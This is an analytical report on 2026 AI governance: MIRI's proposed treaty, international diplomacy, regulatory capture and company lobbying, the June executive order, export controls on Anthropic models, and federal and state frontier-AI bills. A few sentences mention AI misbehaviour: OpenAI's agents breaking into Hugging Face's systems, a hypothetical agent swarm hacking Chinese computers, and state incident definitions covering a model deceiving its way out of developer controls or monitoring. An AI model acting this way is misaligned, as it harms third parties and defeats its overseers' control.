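The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI proposes stopping the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that could hardly act against either of them, whatever its formal voting rule.

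The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group that stayed below the monitoring limit could not easily break the ban. A group with 160 hidden chips would need only six months.

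Better training methods would gradually weaken the ban. If they cut the computing needed tenfold in two years, a permitted training run could then produce a model that used to take 10^25 FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts research. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI described an international monitoring body but acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work. Inspectors would have to read researchers' work and question them, which many scientists would resent even if they accepted a limit on chips.

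Abecassis, another MIRI researcher, presents the coalition as a defensive military one, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Enforcement could therefore go well beyond trade measures and include military force against a country that trained a forbidden model. If that country had nuclear weapons, enforcing the agreement could itself cause a catastrophe.

Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would demand a drastic response. Amodei is more hopeful about the dangers, and in his view a ban lasting decades would sacrifice far too much. MIRI concedes that no government will adopt the agreement right away. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from people who admit they are neither policymakers nor well versed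 in international law.

| | Altman's forum | Certification of countries | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, experts and others | States | A coalition of states |
| Who decides | The United States leads | The organisation certifies; each state sets its own trade bans | The United States and China lead |
| Inspection | Analysis of models' capabilities and risks | Checks on governments' oversight | Monitoring of chips, training and research |
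| Sanction | Loss of access to technology | Loss of export markets and perhaps chips | Up to military force |

### What did the diplomacy of 2026 create?

Governments held a remarkable number of meetings on AI in 2026, but they have not created anything like these three bodies.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 lunch with AI executives | Discussion of a forum |
| 6 July | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva | A regular place to talk, without power over developers |
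| 21 September | 22 leaders publish *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | A request to explore creating an institution |
| 23 September | Company heads address the UN Security Council | A public briefing |
| September and November | Trump and Xi meet | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Pledges to test models and share warnings |

At the G7 lunch in France, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor. Carney once chaired that board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis. It coordinates financial regulators but cannot force a country to follow its recommendations. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that the forum would be for "democratic countries". Capacity reported that Amodei and Hassabis went further in a closed session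 and asked for a US-led coalition to shape global rules. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued in September, is the clearest request for a new body. It asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This covers two of the four jobs and adds an emergency meeting. It also asked companies for compulsory testing before release, with independent evaluators. The 22 leaders who signed came from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign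 at the launch.

Two days later, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models instead.

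The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to talk to each other. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, Axios reported. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel might still matter in an emergency. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, for example, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it wasn't an attack.

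European governments have continued to make voluntary promises. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on subjects including AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

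### A club or a universal body?

A US-led club could start sooner, because seven governments can agree on a test more easily than the UN's 193 members. Ho and colleagues accepted that urgent risks might at first need a small group. Clubs can also grow. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, largely because their banks need to do business with everyone else's. Hassabis similarly hopes that an American standards body would lead to shared international standards.

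But Ho and colleagues warned that a club can make it harder to enlist other countries later. Latecomers have to accept rules they did not help write, and in AI they may have an alternative. Brookings noted in a review of the summer's AI summits that China wants to build its own institutions for governing AI. A government that disliked the American club's rules could join the Chinese one and download Chinese models.

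A universal body would have more legitimacy, particularly in poorer countries that will be affected by AI but have no frontier developer. The leaders who signed the September call wanted oversight that would not widen the gap in access to AI. But a universal body that needed the consent of both the United States and China could do nothing that either opposed, and the United States currently opposes any new global structure.

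China's participation matters more for some tasks than for others. A club of countries that didn't include China could still agree on how to test AI models for hacking skill, and other countries could copy the test. But a verified agreement between the United States and China would do more to achieve a long slowdown of frontier development than the signatures of a hundred countries with no frontier developers. Other countries would still have a stake in that agreement, since they would bear the consequences if it failed.

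A sensible compromise would be to open the club to any country that meets its technical standards, whatever its form of government. Under Trager and colleagues' certification, China could in principle qualify. A forum for "democratic countries" would exclude China from the start, and Fu's speech suggests how China would describe such a forum to other countries.

### The foreign open-weight model under the three designs

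Kimi K3, a real model, closely resembles this test system. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 as a free download, and it rivalled the best American models, according to Fortune (2026). US officials discussed a ban, which several leading figures in American AI opposed.

Under Altman's plan, a developer that gives away its model's weights would have little to gain from the forum. The forum could test the model after release and warn its members, but it could not make the developer add safeguards. The model would also weaken the forum by giving countries a free alternative to the access that members get. OpenAI might not want strict rules on such models. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

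Certification would make the developer's own government responsible for checks. To get a certificate, China would have to check a model like this before release, the only time a check can prevent its spread. If China went without one, certified countries could refuse Chinese products and services that relied on the model, but they could not stop their own residents from downloading it.

MIRI's agreement would prevent the developer from training a successor, because that would take far more than 10^24 FLOP. It would do much less about copies that people already had. Compressed to one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, and 16 H100 chips together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A criminal group could therefore run the model on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring.

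## Who would the new institutions answer to?

If an institution can delay a model worth billions of dollars, the model's developer has a strong reason to influence it. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of attempting this with safety rules that only large companies can afford. Many policy experts worry instead that AI companies will use their influence to get weak rules or none.

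### Why an industry might welcome regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can profit from the government's power to compel people in four main ways: subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are often less attractive than they look, because new firms arrive to share the money. American oil refiners, for example, had quotas on imported oil that cost the public at least $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with newcomers.

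Five billion dollars a year was about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, while the refiners had far more at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler thought such industries would use lobbying, campaign money, and jobs for politicians after they leave office.

AI companies could gain in at least two of the four ways that Stigler said industries benefit from regulation. Requiring a licence to train frontier models would limit new competitors, and restricting open-weight models would suppress a cheap substitute for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But the same rules might also prevent cyberattacks, so a rule that profits AI companies isn't necessarily bad for the public.

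Stigler's evidence had this weakness. In the early 1930s, American states where railways carried freight long distances allowed heavier trucks. Stigler inferred that railways had won restrictions on trucks in states with shorter hauls, where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, suggest instead that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The theory also fits badly with what happened after Stigler published it. Within a decade or so, Congress removed many of the rules that had protected established airlines and trucking companies, and industries had failed to stop a series of environmental laws.

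### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

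| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts record what a small, non-random group of experts had noticed, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. They don't measure how well each channel works.

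Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that AI companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A company can also shift the focus from one danger to another. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in war.

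In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 examples, most often of claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and of companies breaking laws or interpreting them contentiously. These are not 249 proven cases of capture, because regulation sometimes does stifle innovation and the count depends on what journalists chose to report.

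Companies gain influence by controlling information, because officials need their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and companies know more than officials. Experts in the interviews complained, for example, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

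Public comments offer a partial test of this concern. When a US agency considers a rule, anyone can send it written evidence, and companies could in theory overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

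Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But citations don't show whose comments officials believed, and companies have other ways to reach officials. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

People also move between government and industry. One expert recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Such moves can matter even when nobody breaks a rule, because an official who earns $180,000 and hopes for a $1 million job at an AI lab may avoid making enemies there.

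A lab that pays a large share of a regulator's budget can similarly influence it without threatening to leave, because the staff can work out what would happen if the lab left. Money can also influence the people who write the laws. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding, and companies can pay to fill them.

Wei and colleagues use "capture" only for cases where industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, most of their interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but most feared that companies would capture it by getting weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The interviews predate the company plans of 2026, so they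 don't show whether those plans would favour the largest companies.

### Would the company plans favour giants?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge after Amodei proposed a federal law on 30 November 2026. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that small companies that customise models for business customers could not absorb them.

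If outside evaluations, better security and extra staff cost every covered developer the same amount, say $20 million a year, that fixed cost would be a heavier burden on small companies than on large ones.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption up to $500 million | If the companies share the cost by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% | 0.12% |
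| $100 million | 20% | 0 | 0.12% |

The cost would hardly affect the largest company but might force the smallest to close. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of similar effects in other industries. After the 2008 crisis, for instance, new American banking rules were meant to make banks safer, but many smaller banks could not afford the costs and left the business.

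A size threshold removes the burden from the smallest companies. Anthropic's June framework, for example, exempts developers below its limits on both AI revenue and research spending. A company with $100 million in revenue would be exempt if it spent, say, $300 million on research, however large its models were. A start-up that spent more than $1 billion on research would have to comply, but $20 million would be less than 2 percent of its research budget.

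Sacks thinks the framework's computing threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put it at about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he warned that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would be right about a law with only a computing threshold, because more companies will cross it as chips get cheaper. Most start-ups would not be covered if the law also included the financial condition. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, also argues that many thresholds fail to protect small developers, and recommends basing them on revenue.

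Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. The exemptions in its proposals support his claim. Stigler would also have expected them, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

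The company in the middle has a stronger complaint. If its revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million, it would gain $2 million in sales but take on $20 million in costs. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage, though more over larger rivals such as OpenAI or Meta than over start-ups. The former congressional staff member in the interviews suggested that big companies like to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, for example, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

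The exemption leaves a safety risk, because a small company can build a dangerous model. As training gets cheaper, the developer of such a model becomes more likely to fall below both financial limits. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

A law could instead cover every developer of a dangerous model and divide the cost by revenue. In the example, the three companies together would need $60 million a year, and each would pay about 0.12 percent of its revenue. The largest would pay about $59 million, the middle one about $600,000 and the smallest about $120,000. A common fund could pay evaluators' fees this way, but the approach would work less well for security or for the time a company's own staff spend on compliance.

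Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability costs nothing until someone gets hurt, which helps careful start-ups. But a $1 billion judgment would equal 2 percent of the largest company's annual revenue and ten times the smallest's. The smallest company would probably go bankrupt, and its victims would lose most of their compensation.

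### What companies say and what they lobby for

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw the licences. A month later, *Time* published records of OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, though people might use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI said it had commented at the officials' request and supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

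The paper predates Altman's testimony, so OpenAI may have changed its mind. But the company later moved away from licensing, and its June 2026 plan gives the government no veto, on the grounds that there should be no single gatekeeper.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken different sides on specific bills.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
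| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments instead |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked the White House for preemption |
| Massachusetts bill (2026) | Supports it | Opposes it |

OpenAI usually argues that frontier safety is a national matter, and that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation without making anyone safer. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one, so preemption in 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them. Amodei called the proposed ten-year ban on state rules too blunt. Congress rejected it, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

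Anthropic's record is also mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It now wants a federal agency that can act before harm occurs. Anthropic says it changed its position because Claude Mythos has since shown that the risks are real.

The Massachusetts bill would make developers hire independent evaluators to look for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. OpenAI recommended annual audits like those in an Illinois bill, and warned that "fragmented oversight" would have a bad result. Annual audits would be cheaper, but a company can release several models between audits. The reports in Anthropic's own framework are due only every six months, so the company is supporting a stricter schedule than the one it wrote.

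Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an individual, so the group's positions are not necessarily OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, saying that people who want those safeguards also needed an organised voice. Even if both sides are sincere, a legislator who votes on an AI regulator now has to consider how AI money might affect the next election.

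Companies without a plan of their own also lobby. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly lobbied against an AI standards body, although Musk had called Hassabis's proposal for one thoughtful. Companies risk little by praising a plan that no government has taken up. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

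Companies can also benefit from calling for rules that never become law. ABC News suggested that warnings about AI help Anthropic and OpenAI win public favour and look like cautious leaders to investors. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company's support for a particular bill is better evidence that it wants regulation, because the bill could pass and cost it money.

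### Safeguards against capture

No single safeguard protects an agency from every kind of influence. An agency with secure public funding might still depend on companies for information or lose its best staff to them. The table lists eight safeguards and some of the proposals that include them.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointments | Companies choosing their own overseers | Hassabis's plan, which has a majority of independent board members |
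| A levy that firms cannot withhold | Threats to stop paying | Thomas's levy on computing power; an optional fund for evaluators in Anthropic's plan |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials pleasing a future employer | Anderljung and colleagues for officials; Brundage and colleagues for auditors |
| Published reasons | Secret favours and mistakes | OpenAI's plan for government findings; Anthropic's plan for evaluators' reviews |
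| Court review | Arbitrary or political orders | Anthropic's plan |
| An inspector general | Waste and misconduct inside the agency | Federal law already provides one for the Commerce Department, and so for CAISSI |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies hiding dangers | The OpenAI and Anthropic plans |
| A formal seat for public-interest groups | Industry dominating the discussion | Nguyen and colleagues' reserved seats; the AI Now Institute's advisory committees |

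The White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, does little to prevent capture.

A regulator that is independent of companies still needs protection from a president who might punish it for an unwelcome decision. In 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, as well as members of several commissions that Congress had meant to be independent. Fixed terms therefore protect a regulator only if the courts enforce them. But when nobody can dismiss an agency's leaders, voters also find it harder to correct the agency. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting courts review its decisions constrain it without giving a politician control.

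Cooling-off periods can make it harder to hire good staff. Suppose a government engineer could earn $1 million a year at an AI lab, but would first have to spend two years after leaving government in other work at $200,000 a year. The wait would cost the engineer $1.6 million, and many engineers would refuse the government job. A milder rule would let former officials join a lab immediately but forbid them to lobby their old colleagues for a time. This would stop them from being paid to use their contacts, but not from being lenient, while still in office, with a lab they hoped to join.

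Officials can reduce their dependence on company information by getting it from more than one source. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government with several licensed private regulators would have several sources of data and expertise. The regulators could still collude, so the government would need some experts of its own.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the most ambitious safeguard in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They would give a public-interest group the right to see all the information that the regulator has, to join negotiations between the regulator and a company, and to sue the company if the regulator will not. The right to sue can make smaller fines enough to deter violations. In the two-company race, a company gains 1 by going fast. If a captured agency punishes only one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 10 to deter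 the company. If a group also successfully sues over half the violations that the agency ignores, the chance of punishment rises to 55 percent, and any fine above about 1.8 is enough.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserved seats, which would give groups a voice but less power than a right to sue. Giving a group full access to information would be dangerous when a test reveals how to make a biological weapon, so some of its members would need security clearance. An AI company could also try to win over the group. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the seat.

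Outsiders other than public-interest groups would also want a seat at a new institution. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could pressure a central AI regulator to protect them from competition. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. If the law let the group holding the seat sue only over safety violations, a profession would find it harder to use the seat to protect its members' income.

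### Who could challenge a decision about the four test systems?

If an agency under Anthropic's plan blocked the cyber model, the developer could go to court at once, but a hospital that feared an attack would struggle to challenge a decision to allow it. American courts usually decline to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law, and the hospital would have trouble proving an injury before any attack had happened. An agency has a reason to be lenient if it can expect a lawsuit whenever it is strict and almost never when it is lenient. Giving a public-interest group the right to sue would make the legal risks of the two choices more even.

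People outside the company can't challenge a decision about an in-house model if they don't know the model exists. Whistleblower protection matters most here, because an employee may be the only person who understands the danger and is willing to report it. The protection has to cover reports of danger even if the company is breaking no law by using the model.

A ban on the foreign open-weight model would benefit American companies that sell competing models, so it is the decision most like Stigler's oil quotas. The ban could still be justified, but the agency should have to publish its evidence that the model is dangerous, and American businesses that rely on the model should be able to contest that evidence in court.

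The hiring tool's developer has little lobbying power, but the employers who use such tools have plenty. Each rejected applicant has little reason to spend months studying the software, but an organisation that represented thousands of applicants could pay an expert to examine it once. The organisation would need access to the tool's results and the right to sue under discrimination law, neither of which a seat on a frontier safety board would provide.

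## Which proposals have governments adopted?

By December 2026, governments had put mainly the mildest proposals into law. California requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety policies, and both California and the EU require them to report serious incidents. Bills would require approval before release and limit training, but none has become law. The US government has nevertheless held back models made by two companies, once with export controls and once through informal pressure.

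### The executive order of 2 June

Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* describes an earlier, tougher draft of the order, which reportedly included a compulsory 90-day review before release. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him beforehand.

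The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let defenders, such as critical infrastructure operators, find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

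The label depends only on skill at cyberattacks, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so neither developers nor the public could use it to sue officials who ignored it.

The order's bar on licensing is narrow. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause does not bind Congress or limit the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

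### How the government held back Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the directive covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate these users from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised other AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

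Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reason for it. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access to an ability "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the directive did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that the restrictions ended in late June, after weeks of talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards.

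The government seems to have issued no formal order against GPT-5.6. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered the model only to selected partners. It released the model to the public on 9 July, after officials approved. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

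For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system, although no law required licenses. Officials obtained changes from both companies, which is more than OpenAI's June plan would let them demand. But the public never learned what standard the models had to meet, so a rival could not have designed its own model to meet it. Anthropic had received a directive, which it could have challenged in court. OpenAI had agreed to wait, so it had no decision to appeal.

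### Three federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Its first serious attempt in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three states' laws on frontier developers. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it turned the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing unless Congress fixed how it overrode state laws.

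The sponsors responded on 23 July by introducing the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. The act would displace state rules only on catastrophic risk. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* lists auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure as the subjects on which it would displace new state laws. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

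Trahan has since revised the bill again, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined this version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
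|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
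| Power to block | Dangerous models | No release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous models, with emergency orders to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

All three focus on frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later modifications. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that developers would have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had spent more on AI development over the previous 36 months, which is much like Anthropic's spending test.

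The FRONTIER Act most resembles Anthropic's June framework, since it relies on private evaluators and lets the government step in when a model is dangerous. It also borrows from Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so it lacks the government-set outcomes that are meant to stop private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market from competing by being lenient.

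The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, similar to the deployment licence proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would improve on the administration's improvised approach over the summer if it included published criteria and a right of appeal, but the regulator would still need an agreed pass mark.

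The SAFE AI Act is closest to the law Amodei outlined in November, except that government staff would do the testing, as Stein and colleagues recommended for the most dangerous abilities. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use as well as before release. The in-house model would therefore need testing before its developer used it, while under the MONITOR Act's approval rule the developer would need permission only to release it. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources it uses to develop them. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

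Another strength of the SAFE AI Act is that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might have had a claim under this rule when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The hospital attacked by a criminal using the cyber model might not have had one, because the model would have done what its user asked. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and due process for companies.

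The draft bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not have to admit evaluators until about December 2028.

None of these bills would adopt the AI Now Institute's suggestion to require proof that a model is beneficial, and none would address the hiring tool. They do meet one of civil-society groups' main demands, that federal law should not weaken stronger state protections.

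### What the states require

California's SB 53 is much narrower than its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, and omits two of that bill's provisions. One would have forbidden companies to release or use models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The other would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

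SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and works mainly through disclosure:

- Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.
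- Large developers must send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- Companies may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers.

The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California should learn something about an in-house model from the summaries, even if the developer never sells it. But the developer writes the summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot order the developer to stop using the model.

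New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that forbade the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made the law much more like California's. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can sue any that fail to report or that lie.

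The states' definition of an incident includes cases where a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June federal draft omitted these cases. The draft did cover some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone.

The Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations every four months, but it has not become law. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, and the state may be the first to require regular outside audits.

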